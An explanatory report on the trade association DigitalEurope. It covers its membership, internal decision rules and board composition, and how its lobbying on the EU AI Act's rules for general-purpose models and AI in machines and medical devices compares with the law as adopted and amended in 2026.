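# DigitalEurope's members and their interests in AI regulation

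## Who the members are and how DigitalEurope decides

DigitalEurope is a Brussels trade association for companies that make digital technology and, increasingly, companies in other industries that depend on it. It began in 1999 as EICTA, the European Information and Communications Technology Industry Association. Its corporate members include Microsoft, Siemens and Roche. National trade associations, such as Bitkom in Germany and techUK in Britain, are also members and have member companies of their own. DigitalEurope represents all its members by writing position papers on EU laws, meeting commissioners and ministers, and commenting on draft technical standards.

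Most of DIGITALEUROPE's recent growth has come from corporate members. Its *AI Act trilogues* (2023), a position paper for the last round of negotiations on the EU's AI law, lists 105 corporate members and 41 national associations in October 2023. By February 2026 there were 120 and 43, according to its statement to the Business and Human Rights Centre (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026), and in November 2026 its website listed 137 and 45. The 2026 budget in its *Memorandum* (2025) was based on a net gain of only six corporate members that year. The association also claims to represent more than 56,000 businesses, including those that belong to the national associations.

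The members that joined in 2025 include several that are not technology companies in the usual sense, such as the arms manufacturer KNDS, the carmaker Renault, the hearing-aid maker Sonova, and the American financial companies JPMorgan and American Express.

### What members can gain or lose from AI law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, and what a company wants from the Act depends largely on its role. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. Providers carry most of the duties, and the strictest apply to *high-risk systems*. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers (Annex III), or because it is part of a product that safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). The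 provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

The Act has separate duties for makers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Those companies are *downstream* of the model maker. Suppose Philips sells a hospital a scanner with software that flags possible tumours. Philips is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the software runs on a Google model, Philips is also a downstream company and needs information from Google to meet its own obligations.

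The table sorts some of the members on the October 2023 list by their stake in these rules.

| Group | Examples | What AI law can cost or give them |
|---|---|---|
| Model and cloud companies | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta | They carry the duties for general-purpose models, and their costs fall if the law leaves more of the work to their customers. |
| Chip makers | Nvidia, Intel | The Act does not regulate chips, so their main stake is in how much computing power their customers go on to buy. |
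| Device makers | Apple, Samsung | Requirements can delay or change an AI feature on a phone, but a single EU rulebook is cheaper to follow than 27 national ones. |
| Telecoms equipment makers | Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei (which the association later suspended) | AI that keeps a network running safely can count as high-risk, and rules on who may supply equipment can open or close a market. |
| Business software companies | SAP, Workday | Tools for hiring and managing staff can be high-risk, and where they run on another company's model, duties on the model maker bring useful information. |
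| Manufacturers | Siemens, Bosch, Schneider Electric | AI in a machine can bring a second set of requirements on top of product-safety law, and one combined assessment would save time and testing. |
| Health companies | Philips, Roche | Many of their products already need approval from an outside body, and extra checks can lengthen the queue. |
| Users in finance | ING, Banco Santander, CaixaBank | Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so banks have duties as deployers (and as providers if they build the system), but they gain firmer assurances about what they buy. |

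The groups overlap. Google sells both phones and models, Nvidia sells chips and publishes models, and Siemens makes industrial software, builds machines and uses AI in its own factories. A rule that moves compliance work from the model maker to the downstream company can help one division of such a firm and burden another.

The 2023 list includes Red Hat but not its owner, IBM, and it also omits OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. None of these four is among the members that joined in 2025, but one of them may have joined in 2024 or 2026, which neither list covers. In 2023, the members that made AI models were large companies with many other businesses, not specialist AI laboratories.

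About 40 of the 105 companies on that list had their headquarters in the United States. The proportion seems to have held. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Membership Survey* (2025), 32 European companies, 29 American ones and 16 from Japan or elsewhere in Asia answered one question, so the American share was again a little under two-fifths. The association describes this mix differently to different audiences. A January 2026 filing under American lobbying law, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), describes it as representing "leading US and EU technology companies". A month later, responding to the charge that it speaks mainly for Big Tech, the association called large technology companies a small part of a broad membership. That is fair enough as a count of members, but it doesn't reflect a company's size or how much work it puts in.

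Some members joined for reasons other than AI law. In DIGITALEUROPE's published testimonials, Nvidia's representative talks about training courses in AI skills, and Roche's talks about digital health. A company that joined for such reasons may have little to contribute to discussions of model makers' duties.

### The national associations

Several countries have more than one association in DigitalEurope. Germany has Bitkom, for the digital economy, and ZVEI, for the electrical and electronics industry. Denmark, France and Poland each had three on the 2023 list. Membership is open to associations from any country geographically in Europe, so the list also includes associations from the non-EU countries Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Turkey, Ukraine and Moldova.

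DIGITALEUROPE's *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023) require overlap between the two halves of the membership. A company can join only if it belongs, or is about to belong, to at least one member association in a European country where it has major operations. Bitkom, for example, has over 2,200 member companies, including half of the 40 companies in Germany's main share index, according to *Bitkom e.V*, a profile on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A large German company can thus argue for its view in DigitalEurope under its own name and, if it persuades its fellow Bitkom members, through Bitkom as well. Belonging to both does not give a company control of a national association, where it is one of hundreds or thousands of members.

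Another rule in the by-laws commits members, in their work for DigitalEurope, to pursue only the interests of the digital technology industry, even if their own business is broader. This is easy for a software company but harder for newer members such as banks and carmakers, which mostly buy digital technology. If the rule were enforced, they might have to set aside their interests as customers.

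### How a position is made

Each year members vote on which subjects the staff should spend time on. In the survey for 2026, which drew 138 responses (86% of members), the Digital Omnibus came first with 87 top-priority votes. The survey listed this set of Commission proposals to amend EU digital laws as the Digital Simplification Package. Implementation of the AI Act came second with 66, and a planned law on cloud and AI development third with 43. The ranking matters to the staff personally because their bonuses depend partly on how members rate the association's effect on policy, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Memorandum* (2024).

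Members' experts then take up a subject in a working group, which sits under one of six policy groups. Several of these policy groups deal with AI. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *Member Priorities Survey 2025* (2025), the Data Economy group handles the AI Act, AI standards and copyright, while a group for industries that are becoming digital handles AI in healthcare and finance. The Single Market group handles the general framework of EU product law. A question about AI in a medical scanner could reasonably go to any of the three, and different people would discuss it in each.

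A member may send any reasonable number of staff to a policy group but has only one vote there. A subject should normally stay on a group's work plan only if at least a tenth of the group's members will actively contribute to it. A fairly small number of companies can therefore do most of the drafting, and a company with a large Brussels office is better placed to be among them than one with a single lobbyist.

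The chair's job is to find a text that the members can accept, and the by-laws define how much acceptance is enough. Suppose the members of a policy group cast 50 votes on a draft. If five or fewer are still opposed, the group has consensus, and the association may record the objections internally but leaves them out of the published paper. If six to sixteen are still opposed, the paper can go ahead as the view of a broad majority, and the opponents are entitled to a visible note of their reservations. If seventeen or more (over a third) are still opposed, there is no common position, and staff may instead write a paper that sets out the conflicting views and the reasons for each.

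Members promise to keep objecting only when a "highly important interest" of their own is threatened, and they must formally give the chair their reasons. Members with a particular business interest may also bypass this procedure and publish their own position in DigitalEurope's name if it does not conflict with the association's general principles, other members have had the chance to enter a reservation, and the Director General approves.

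A published paper with no note of dissent is therefore weak evidence that the members agreed. Up to a tenth of the votes may have been cast against it, and other members may have objected early and then dropped their objections, or stayed out because they had no stake in the issue.

Policy groups propose their chairs and vice-chairs, and the board appoints them. DIGITALEUROPE's *Ask the DG* (2026), a member briefing on that year's elections, reports that 64% of policy-group chairs were European, 29% American and 7% Asian in spring 2026. No member organisation may hold more than five chair or vice-chair posts across all the groups, or more than one chair among the six policy groups. Each group's leadership must include both a company and a national association. DIGITALEUROPE's *2026 Policy election Voting form* (2026) shows that people from Philips and the Italian association Anitec-Assinform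 held two of the leading posts in the AI and data working group in May 2026. Neither organisation is a major maker of general-purpose models.

The Executive Board sits above the groups. It sets priorities, approves major strategic positions, admits new members and can suspend existing ones. Companies and national associations each elect ten of its twenty members. The board tries to reach consensus before voting. If it votes, a decision needs two-thirds of those present or represented. When all twenty take part, neither side can pass a decision alone, and any seven members can block one.

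### Votes and money

DigitalEurope describes its voting system as "one member, one vote". On its statutes page, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) explains that corporate members have equal weight whatever their size, revenue or location. This is accurate for companies, but a corporate group can include more than one member. The 2023 member list has separate entries for Google and Waymo, which share a parent company, and for Siemens and its majority-owned subsidiary Siemens Healthineers.

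The statutes give each country's national associations three votes to share equally. Germany's two associations, Bitkom and ZVEI, would have one and a half votes each, while techUK, the only British association on the 2023 list, would have three. The only exception is the election of the president and vice-president, in which every company and every association has one vote. Ordinary decisions in the General Assembly, where all members meet, need a two-thirds majority among the companies and another among the associations.

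All companies pay the same fee, about €55,000 a year, based on the 2026 budget's figure of €110,000 for two full memberships. Membership fees make up €7.4 million of a budgeted income of €10.1 million. One company's fee is about half a percent of total income, so a company that threatened to leave would have little financial leverage unless several did so together. The budget also expected €900,000 from sponsorship, which the equal-fee rule does not cover.

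The €10.1 million pays for all of the association's work, including events and EU-funded projects, not just lobbying. Figures for lobbying are usually taken from the EU Transparency Register, where organisations declare what they spend on lobbying the EU institutions. An analysis of the register by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl placed DigitalEurope among the ten biggest spenders in the digital sector, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft were also in the top ten, each with its own lobbying budget in addition to its DigitalEurope fee.

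### The boards of 2023 and 2026

In June 2023, as the AI Act entered its final negotiations, American companies held five of the ten company seats. The board that DIGITALEUROPE (2023) announced had people from Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Dell and Rockwell Automation alongside Nokia, Ericsson, Siemens, SAP and Schneider Electric. By July 2026 Cisco was the only American company left. The five European companies were all still there, and Capgemini, Netcompany, Philips and Schwarz Digits had taken the other places. (The press release from DIGITALEUROPE (2026) gives ten company seats but names eleven people. The version on the association's website marks one of them, Marc Nézet of Nemetschek, as an advisor.)

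DIGITALEUROPE's membership is nearly two-fifths American. American companies held more than that share of the company seats in 2023 and far less in 2026. The drop came from who stood for election, not from European members voting against American candidates. DIGITALEUROPE's *Official ballot form* (2026) lists nine candidates for the company seats, and Cisco's was the only one from an American company. He was elected. The two unsuccessful candidates came from ESET, a Slovak security company, and Japan's NTT Data.

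It is less clear why so few Americans stood. One possible reason is that board members can serve only two consecutive two-year terms, though a company may then nominate someone else. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) thanked Google's and Intel's departing representatives in June 2025, and Microsoft's was still on the board in April 2026. Members were also asked on the ballot to consider a "strong European presence" and a balance between the digital sector and industries that are becoming digital. New seniority rules may also have played a part, since candidates now have to be close to the global or European chief executive.

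A board seat gives a company a say over priorities, major strategic positions and who chairs the groups. But board members are supposed to act in the interests of the association, not their employer, and most of the detailed argument about a law takes place in the policy and working groups, where Google and Microsoft can take part like any other member. Companies can also take part through the executive councils of senior business leaders that DigitalEurope has run since 2025 for finance, health, energy, defence and the public sector. In April 2026 North Americans made up 37.5% of the councils' members, close to the American share of DigitalEurope's membership. The loss of four board seats therefore probably reduced American companies' control over what the association works on, but it is much weaker evidence that they lost influence over the content of a paper on the AI Act.

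DigitalEurope's by-laws require members to keep internal documents, including draft position papers, confidential during their membership and for two years after they leave. Outsiders could learn more about members' influence from minutes and early drafts than from a membership list. Without those documents, they have to compare what companies asked for in public with what DigitalEurope later published.

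## Rules for general-purpose AI: model makers and the companies that build on them

If a law on general-purpose AI regulates the model itself, the duties fall on its maker, such as Google or Microsoft. If it regulates how the model is used, they fall on the company that turns the model into a product and on the customer that works with it. Any division of these duties therefore burdens some of DigitalEurope's members more than others.

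A European software company might build a CV-screening tool on an American company's model and sell it to an employer. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, sorting CVs is a high-risk use, so the software company is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is its deployer. The table compares their duties and the model maker's under three versions of the law.

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | DigitalEurope's request, October 2023 | The AI Act, as amended in 2026 |
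|---|---|---|---|
| American model maker | Assess and reduce risks, guard against bias in the data, test the model throughout its life, limit energy use, register the model, document it for companies that build on it, and summarise copyrighted training data | Supply documentation and information, with any other duties kept general and within what a developer can control | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most capable models must also test them and reduce their risks |
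| European software company | Meet all the high-risk requirements | The same, with help from the model maker and freedom to divide the work by contract | The same, with a written agreement on the help its suppliers must give |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool and assess its effect on fundamental rights | Follow the instructions and oversee the tool, with no separate rights assessment | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. Most private employers need no rights assessment |

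Article 28b of the Parliament's version set the duties for makers of "foundation models", the usual term in 2023. It applied only to the makers, as the law firm Sidley explains in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). Companies using the models could still fall under the high-risk rules.

The software company's duties are nearly the same in all three versions, which differ mainly in how much the model maker has already checked and passed on. Suppose the model tends to rank applicants with foreign names lower. The Parliament's text would have required the maker to look for bias in its data before selling the model, while under DigitalEurope's version the software company would have depended more on its own testing.

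A serious argument for regulating the use of a model is that its maker can't judge the risk properly without knowing the use. Bitkom (2023) gives the example of one model that serves as the basis for both a skin-cancer detector and a tool that assesses job applicants. Skin colour is essential information for the detector but must play no part in assessing applicants. The software company that builds on the model knows the use, but it usually can't inspect the training data, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of such companies to run checks that the maker could run once.

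### The requests of October 2023

In its paper for the final negotiations, DIGITALEUROPE asked for a "light-touch approach" to general-purpose AI and called most of Article 28b disproportionate. It accepted that some risk management, data governance and cybersecurity were essential, but wanted any requirements for them to be "high-level, indicative". It also criticised the version from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. That version could have extended high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might have a high-risk use.

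The paper doesn't say which members would benefit. The gains and costs described here are inferences from the members' businesses.

Light rules for models would have saved Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta the most work. They could also have helped an industrial company that wanted to train its own model, as the paper argues. Members that mostly buy models, such as a maker of personnel software or a bank, would probably have lost out, because they would have had less assurance about what they were buying.

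The paper says that "deployers" of general-purpose AI are best placed to meet the Act's full requirements, but it uses the word loosely. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes deployers from integrators, which build a model into a product. Under the Act, most of the high-risk requirements in the CV example fall on the integrator. The request therefore put the main burden on companies like the software firm, and on a bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool on a purchased model.

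The request that most clearly favoured downstream companies was for documentation from the model maker. Providing it would have taken the makers some work and perhaps revealed some trade secrets. The paper is unclear about how far makers should be obliged to provide it. Its summary says any requirements should focus on sharing information, while the main text says the Act should "encourage" cooperation.

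DigitalEurope also wanted companies to be free to divide the compliance work by contract. It had already asked for this in *The AI Act* (2022), a joint statement with its national associations published in the week after ChatGPT's release. Siemens or SAP could probably negotiate reasonable terms with Google, but the small company in the example would probably have to accept the model maker's standard contract. This freedom therefore mainly benefits companies with bargaining power.

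The fifth request was to exempt models released under open-source "or similarly permissive" licences. Meta had the most obvious interest in this, because it released its Llama models under its own licence, which allowed most but not all uses. Downstream companies would have gained cheap models to build on, but they might have received less documentation for them, so this request conflicted with the request for more information.

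Finally, the paper opposed any new duty to disclose copyrighted training data. It argued that EU copyright law already lets rights holders opt out of data mining of their works. This position suited the model makers better than it suited RELX, Pearson, Sony, Sky and Nintendo, which are also on the 2023 list and own a great deal of valuable content. An opt-out is hard to enforce if the owner can't find out what a model maker used. The paper contains no note of reservation from any of these companies, though under the association's rules some of them could have objected without getting one.

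The copyright passage reappeared almost word for word six weeks later in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a statement by six other technology associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and BSA. Both texts call the new duty "out of place in the AI Act". The match shows that the wording circulated among lobby groups, but not who wrote it. The six associations may have copied DigitalEurope, or both texts may have used wording from a company that belongs to several of the groups.

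### Google's and Bitkom's own papers

Two members published or circulated detailed papers of their own in the same month. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI only where it is part of a high-risk application. For the most advanced models, it proposed a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts. It opposed compulsory outside testing and wanted rules on labelling AI-generated content to stay voluntary.

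Much of Google's paper deals with a proposal, then under negotiation, to put stricter duties on a top tier of models. Google rejected computing power, number of users and amount of training data as criteria for that tier. It argued that two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has checked its data and tested the result. It compared good evaluations to crash tests, which measure how a car performs rather than how it was built. If lawmakers insisted on a top tier, Google wanted them to define it by what models can do.

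Bitkom also rejected Article 28b of the Parliament's text and wanted rules for concrete applications. In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), Bitkom had already opposed including general-purpose AI in the Act and asked instead for cooperation that would let the final provider comply.

Bitkom was firmer than DigitalEurope, though, about the information model makers should have to provide. The Council's text let a model maker avoid the high-risk duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. That could have made the model unusable for the software company in the example. Bitkom proposed letting such a company use the model anyway if it took on the maker's duties by contract, and then requiring the maker to provide all the essential information. Bitkom also wanted fewer duties for open models, while DigitalEurope asked for an exemption.

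So DigitalEurope's main position was close to Google's, but that is weak evidence that Google was responsible for it. Bitkom had taken much the same position ten months earlier, and 82% of its members are headquartered in Germany. But Bitkom says that almost all the global technology companies belong to it too, so its view isn't independent of theirs. Downstream companies may also have supported light rules because they expected model makers to pass on the cost of strict ones.

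### The joint statement of November 2023

By November the main dispute was whether the law should impose more than transparency duties on foundation models. France, Germany and Italy wanted to rely largely on self-regulation. On 23 November, DigitalEurope and 32 of its national associations, including Bitkom, ZVEI and France's Numeum, issued *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They backed the member states that wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They also rejected a separate tier for "very capable" or "high-impact" models, which they said "cannot be measured and is not future proof". Google's paper, by contrast, had left room for a tier based on performance.

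The statement argued that heavy rules could drive out new European model makers, though the best known of them, Mistral, was not a member. It also cited a cost of well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees to put one AI-enabled product on the market. That figure applies to companies like the CV-tool maker, not to those that train foundation models. Lighter duties for the American model maker would not directly reduce that cost, and could increase it if the CV-tool maker had to do more testing itself.

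Nine associations on the October member list did not sign: techUK, Belgium's Agoria, Norway's Abelia, Switzerland's Swico, Moldova's ATIC, Denmark's Dansk Erhverv, France's Secimavi, Poland's KIGEIT and the Croatian Chamber of Economy. This doesn't prove that they disagreed, since four are from outside the EU, and an association may also not sign because it has no view or misses a deadline.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that gave DigitalEurope part of what it wanted. The deal dropped most of Article 28b's duties for ordinary models and left the high-risk requirements with the provider of the finished system. The basic duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the law's current text, mostly concern documentation and information.

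But the Act has a top tier for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the kind of threshold Google had opposed. DigitalEurope also lost on copyright, since every model maker must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open models must meet these copyright duties too, but they are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

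### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all makers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those in the top tier.

In spring 2025, a group of associations published *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, an open letter about the third draft of the code. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden that Code of Practice* counted twelve associations, but the letter lists fifteen. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI* also lists fifteen, though the two lists differ by one name. DigitalEurope is on neither list, but ten of the fifteen associations listed in the letter, including Bitkom, Numeum and NLdigital, were on DigitalEurope's 2023 member list.

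The signatories called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and asked for simpler reporting. They also asked for legal certainty for downstream companies, which feared that the law would treat them as model makers if they fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular purpose).

Eight associations from central and eastern Europe, four of them on DigitalEurope's 2023 list, went into much more detail. In their letter of 1 April, Bachvarov, Vinnai, Černiauskas and colleagues (2025) asked the drafters to remove outside risk assessments and a measure on testing models together with downstream companies. They also wanted to drop a measure requiring makers to give regulators and downstream companies additional information, unless the drafters could show a legal basis for it. Finally, they asked to delete a rule that websites opting out of AI training should not become harder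 to find in search engines. Only a company that runs a search engine has much reason to care about that rule. The letter is a reason not to assume that national associations speak mainly for smaller downstream companies.

In its *Digital simplification package* (June 2025), DigitalEurope asked for a guarantee that a company adapting a model would count as its maker under the AI Act only if it made substantial changes that produced a new general-purpose model. This would probably benefit software companies, banks and manufacturers that fine-tune models for their own purposes.

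DigitalEurope also asked for models already on the market to be exempt until their makers changed them significantly. That would have saved work for Google or Microsoft. DigitalEurope argued that the exemption would help customers too, because makers might otherwise withdraw older models that products still depend on. But those customers would have received less documentation. By this time, DigitalEurope had softened its position on copyright, accepting that the Act's copyright duties should apply to older models from August 2027.

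Model makers disagreed over whether to sign the final code, published on 10 July 2025. Meta refused. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Microsoft's president said on the same day that the company would probably sign (Reuters, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025).

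Google signed the code of practice, but Kent Walker of its parent company, Alphabet, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe (Euronews, 2025). Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first 26 signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still listed all three, and Meta was still missing.

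Meta still has to comply with the law despite refusing to sign the code. Companies that sign can show that they comply by following the code, while Meta has to show it in some other way. Model makers therefore disagreed with each other, rather than with their customers, about whether the code was an acceptable way to comply. Bitkom (2025) took a middle position. It welcomed a simpler text that was closer to the law, but criticised the duty on makers of very powerful models to keep searching for any conceivable risk.

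Downstream companies did better on fine-tuning. According to the law firm CMS in *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance of July 2025 limits when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The suggested rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The software company in the example could thus train the American model on thousands of CVs and stay far below the threshold.

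In 2026 downstream companies also gained a clearer right to help from model makers. The Act already required the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page now names suppliers of AI models. This may only confirm what the law already meant, since *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats models as one of the components the original rule covered. The bigger change may be in enforcement, as MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI* reported a provisional agreement to make breaches punishable.

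The amendment is closer to what Bitkom wanted in 2023, when it said model makers should have to give the companies building on their models the information they need. DigitalEurope's June 2025 paper did not ask for a stronger duty on model makers to cooperate.

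## Rules for AI in machines and medical devices: what manufacturers wanted

Siemens, Bosch, Philips and Schneider Electric sold safety-tested products long before the AI Act. EU product laws set out how to make a machine or medical device safe and what to document. For riskier products, they also require an independent inspection company, called a *notified body*, to check the product before it goes on sale. If a product needs this check and AI either helps to keep it safe or is itself the product, the AI Act adds a second set of requirements. Companies that sell only AI models or office software don't face both sets of rules, so manufacturers had their own interest in how the two fit together.

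Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. They apply to products in Section B only once the Commission has written them into the rules for that product. Until 2026, Section A included machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, while cars and aircraft were in Section B.

### One scanner, two laws

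Medical-device law already covers the Philips scanner with software that flags possible tumours. It requires Philips to manage the scanner's risks, keep technical documentation, run a quality-management system and watch for problems after the sale. A notified body checks Philips's work before a hospital can buy the scanner.

The AI Act imposes some of the same requirements and adds others specific to AI. Philips must check whether its training images represent the patients whom the scanner will examine. It must also ensure that the software keeps logs and that a radiologist can understand and overrule a result. If the training data contained few images of younger patients, the software could miss more tumours in them. The AI Act requires Philips to look for that gap in the data, while a check of the finished device might reveal the problem only if the clinical tests included enough young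 patients.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the medical-device procedure, so Philips doesn't need two separate approvals. Philips can also add the AI material to its existing risk and quality files. The original Act worked in much the same way.

Finding a notified body that can assess the AI is harder, because the body needs a separate designation under the AI Act. In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE cited an estimate from TEAM-NB, an association of notified bodies, that only about 20 of the 44 bodies for medical devices planned to apply for one. If Philips's usual body were not among them, Philips would have to join the queue at another. Manufacturers also didn't know whether the new AI standards would fit with those they already followed for their products.

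If medical-device law moved to Section B, Philips would have only one law to follow, and its notified body would not need the extra designation. The Commission would have to write AI requirements into the medical-device rules, and until it did, almost none of the AI Act would apply to the scanner. The hospital's duties as a deployer would no longer apply directly either. Patients' protection would therefore depend on how soon the Commission added those requirements and how thorough they were.

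EU lawmakers were inconsistent about how much the two sets of rules overlap. The preamble to the EU regulation says that the AI Act deals with risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour and complements product law "without duplicating" it. A few paragraphs later, it says that the Act and the machinery law "might lead to overlaps".

### How the request grew

In October 2023, DigitalEurope accepted that the AI Act's requirements would apply directly to products such as machines and medical devices. It asked that existing notified bodies and authorities be allowed to check the new requirements without qualifying again, because some sectors already had too few notified bodies. It was wary of the Parliament's suggestion to add missing AI requirements to the product laws, since this might mean reopening the laws on medical devices, machinery, radio equipment and toys. It wanted companies to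 have at least 48 months to prepare.

By June 2025 DigitalEurope's first request had become incorporation, meaning the Section B approach for every product in Annex I, with the Commission adding AI requirements to sector laws "when necessary". The Commission could do this through secondary rules, without reopening whole laws. DigitalEurope also wanted a guarantee that a sector's rules would never go further than the AI Act. This would matter to a company like Siemens, which sells to many industries and could otherwise have to meet different AI requirements in each.

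The same paper asked for each high-risk requirement to apply only 12 months after publication of the relevant harmonised standard. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The paper sought the delay because the first high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but the experts drafting the standards thought the full set might not be ready before December 2026.

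But this rule had no final deadline. Industry helps write the standards, so slow work by industry could have postponed its own obligations. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish the Commission's power to issue substitute specifications when standards are late, which would have removed the obvious remedy.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates for the requirements to start, but let the Commission start them sooner if it judged that companies had enough support. In its February 2026 position paper *AI omnibus*, DIGITALEUROPE asked for the two dates to be the default, because companies need at least a year to put a new standard into practice. It also wanted lawmakers to pass the delay as a separate law, to give them time to debate larger changes.

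In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate revision of the medical-device laws. This gave DigitalEurope a precedent, and it argued that machinery and radio equipment had the same problems and should also be moved.

### The joint letter and its cost figures

On 12 March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) put both requests, Section B and a separate delay, to the Parliament and the Council. The letter lists 48 associations, including DigitalEurope. Many represent manufacturers, such as Orgalim (technology industries), CECIMO (machine tools), and COCIR and MedTech Europe (medical technology). The carmakers' association ACEA signed too, although cars were already in Section B. Bitkom and ZVEI, which represent Germany's digital and electrical industries, both signed. CCIA and DOT Europe, which represent large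 technology companies, are not on the list.

The letter gives two estimates of what the AI Act costs a small or medium-sized company that develops a high-risk system. The lower one, up to €319,000 at the start and then up to €150,000 a year, comes from the Commission's original impact assessment. The higher one, €600,000 at the start, is based on a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. It includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10–20% of managers' time. The letter says this would cut such a company's profits by 30–40%.

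Both figures are for the total cost of complying with the AI Act, not the extra cost of complying with it alongside a product law. They would apply as much to a start-up selling recruitment software as to a machine builder. They are also of little use for estimating costs at Siemens or Bosch, which can spread the cost of compliance staff over many products.

DigitalEurope later used the higher figure in its press release of 7 May, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), which said that moving machinery to Section B would save a typical small company up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. The figure doesn't measure that saving. A small machine builder will still have to do much of the work included in that figure once the Commission has written the AI requirements into the machinery rules, so the real saving must be smaller. Neither source estimates it.

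### What the new law changed

Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The table compares the final text with what DigitalEurope asked for.

| DigitalEurope's request | The law adopted in June 2026 |
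|---|---|
| Existing notified bodies can check AI without qualifying again (2023) | They can do so for now if authorities have already checked certain competences, but must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. A single application can cover both laws where the product law allows it. |
| At least 48 months to prepare (2023) | Counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, companies get 48 months for AI in products and 40 months for Annex III uses. |
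| Section B for every product in Annex I (2025 and 2026) | Only machinery moves. |
| No requirement until 12 months after its standard appears (2025) | The dates hold even if the standards are late. |
| December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates (2026) | The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The Commission can't bring them forward. |
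| A separate law for the delay (2026) | The delay and the other changes passed together. |
| An end to all registration of AI systems (2025 and 2026) | Registration stays, with a shorter form for systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. |
| An article exempting later units of a design already on sale (2026) | The preamble says that they are exempt as long as the design stays the same, but the article doesn't spell this out. |

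DigitalEurope got the dates it wanted in 2026, and the date for products exactly matches the 48 months it had asked for in 2023. It got less of what it wanted on the content of the rules.

Machinery makers gained the most, but on stricter terms than DigitalEurope had proposed. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, whether or not it considers them necessary. The requirements must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. A Siemens machine and a Philips scanner should therefore face similar requirements from the same day, though under different laws. If the Commission is late, however, only Philips will have new AI requirements to meet.

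Machine makers may also lose the benefit of Article 25 of the AI Act, the rule on written agreements with suppliers. The European Union's regulation strengthens this rule for downstream companies but leaves it out of the list of AI Act provisions that the machinery rules must reflect. That list includes risk management, data quality, human oversight and incident reporting. A machine builder that uses a Google model should still receive the documentation that every maker of a general-purpose model must give downstream companies, but it may have to negotiate for anything more.

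Medical devices stayed in Section A. The Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where medical-device law already gives equal or better protection, and it must adopt the rules for this by August 2027. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, says that this mechanism "effectively addresses any possible overlaps". That claim is premature, because the result depends on rules that the Commission has yet to write. For the scanner, the Commission is most likely to limit duties that medical-device law already covers, such as documentation and quality management. A limit on the duty to check training data for bias would be harder to justify.

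Other changes help manufacturers whose products stay in Section A. AI used only for convenience, better performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. AI in a radio product is no longer high-risk just because the product needs an outside check for interference or its use of the radio spectrum. The law also confirms that when product law lets manufacturers assess a product themselves, adding AI doesn't by itself require them to use a notified body. DigitalEurope had complained about attempts to interpret the Act as requiring one.

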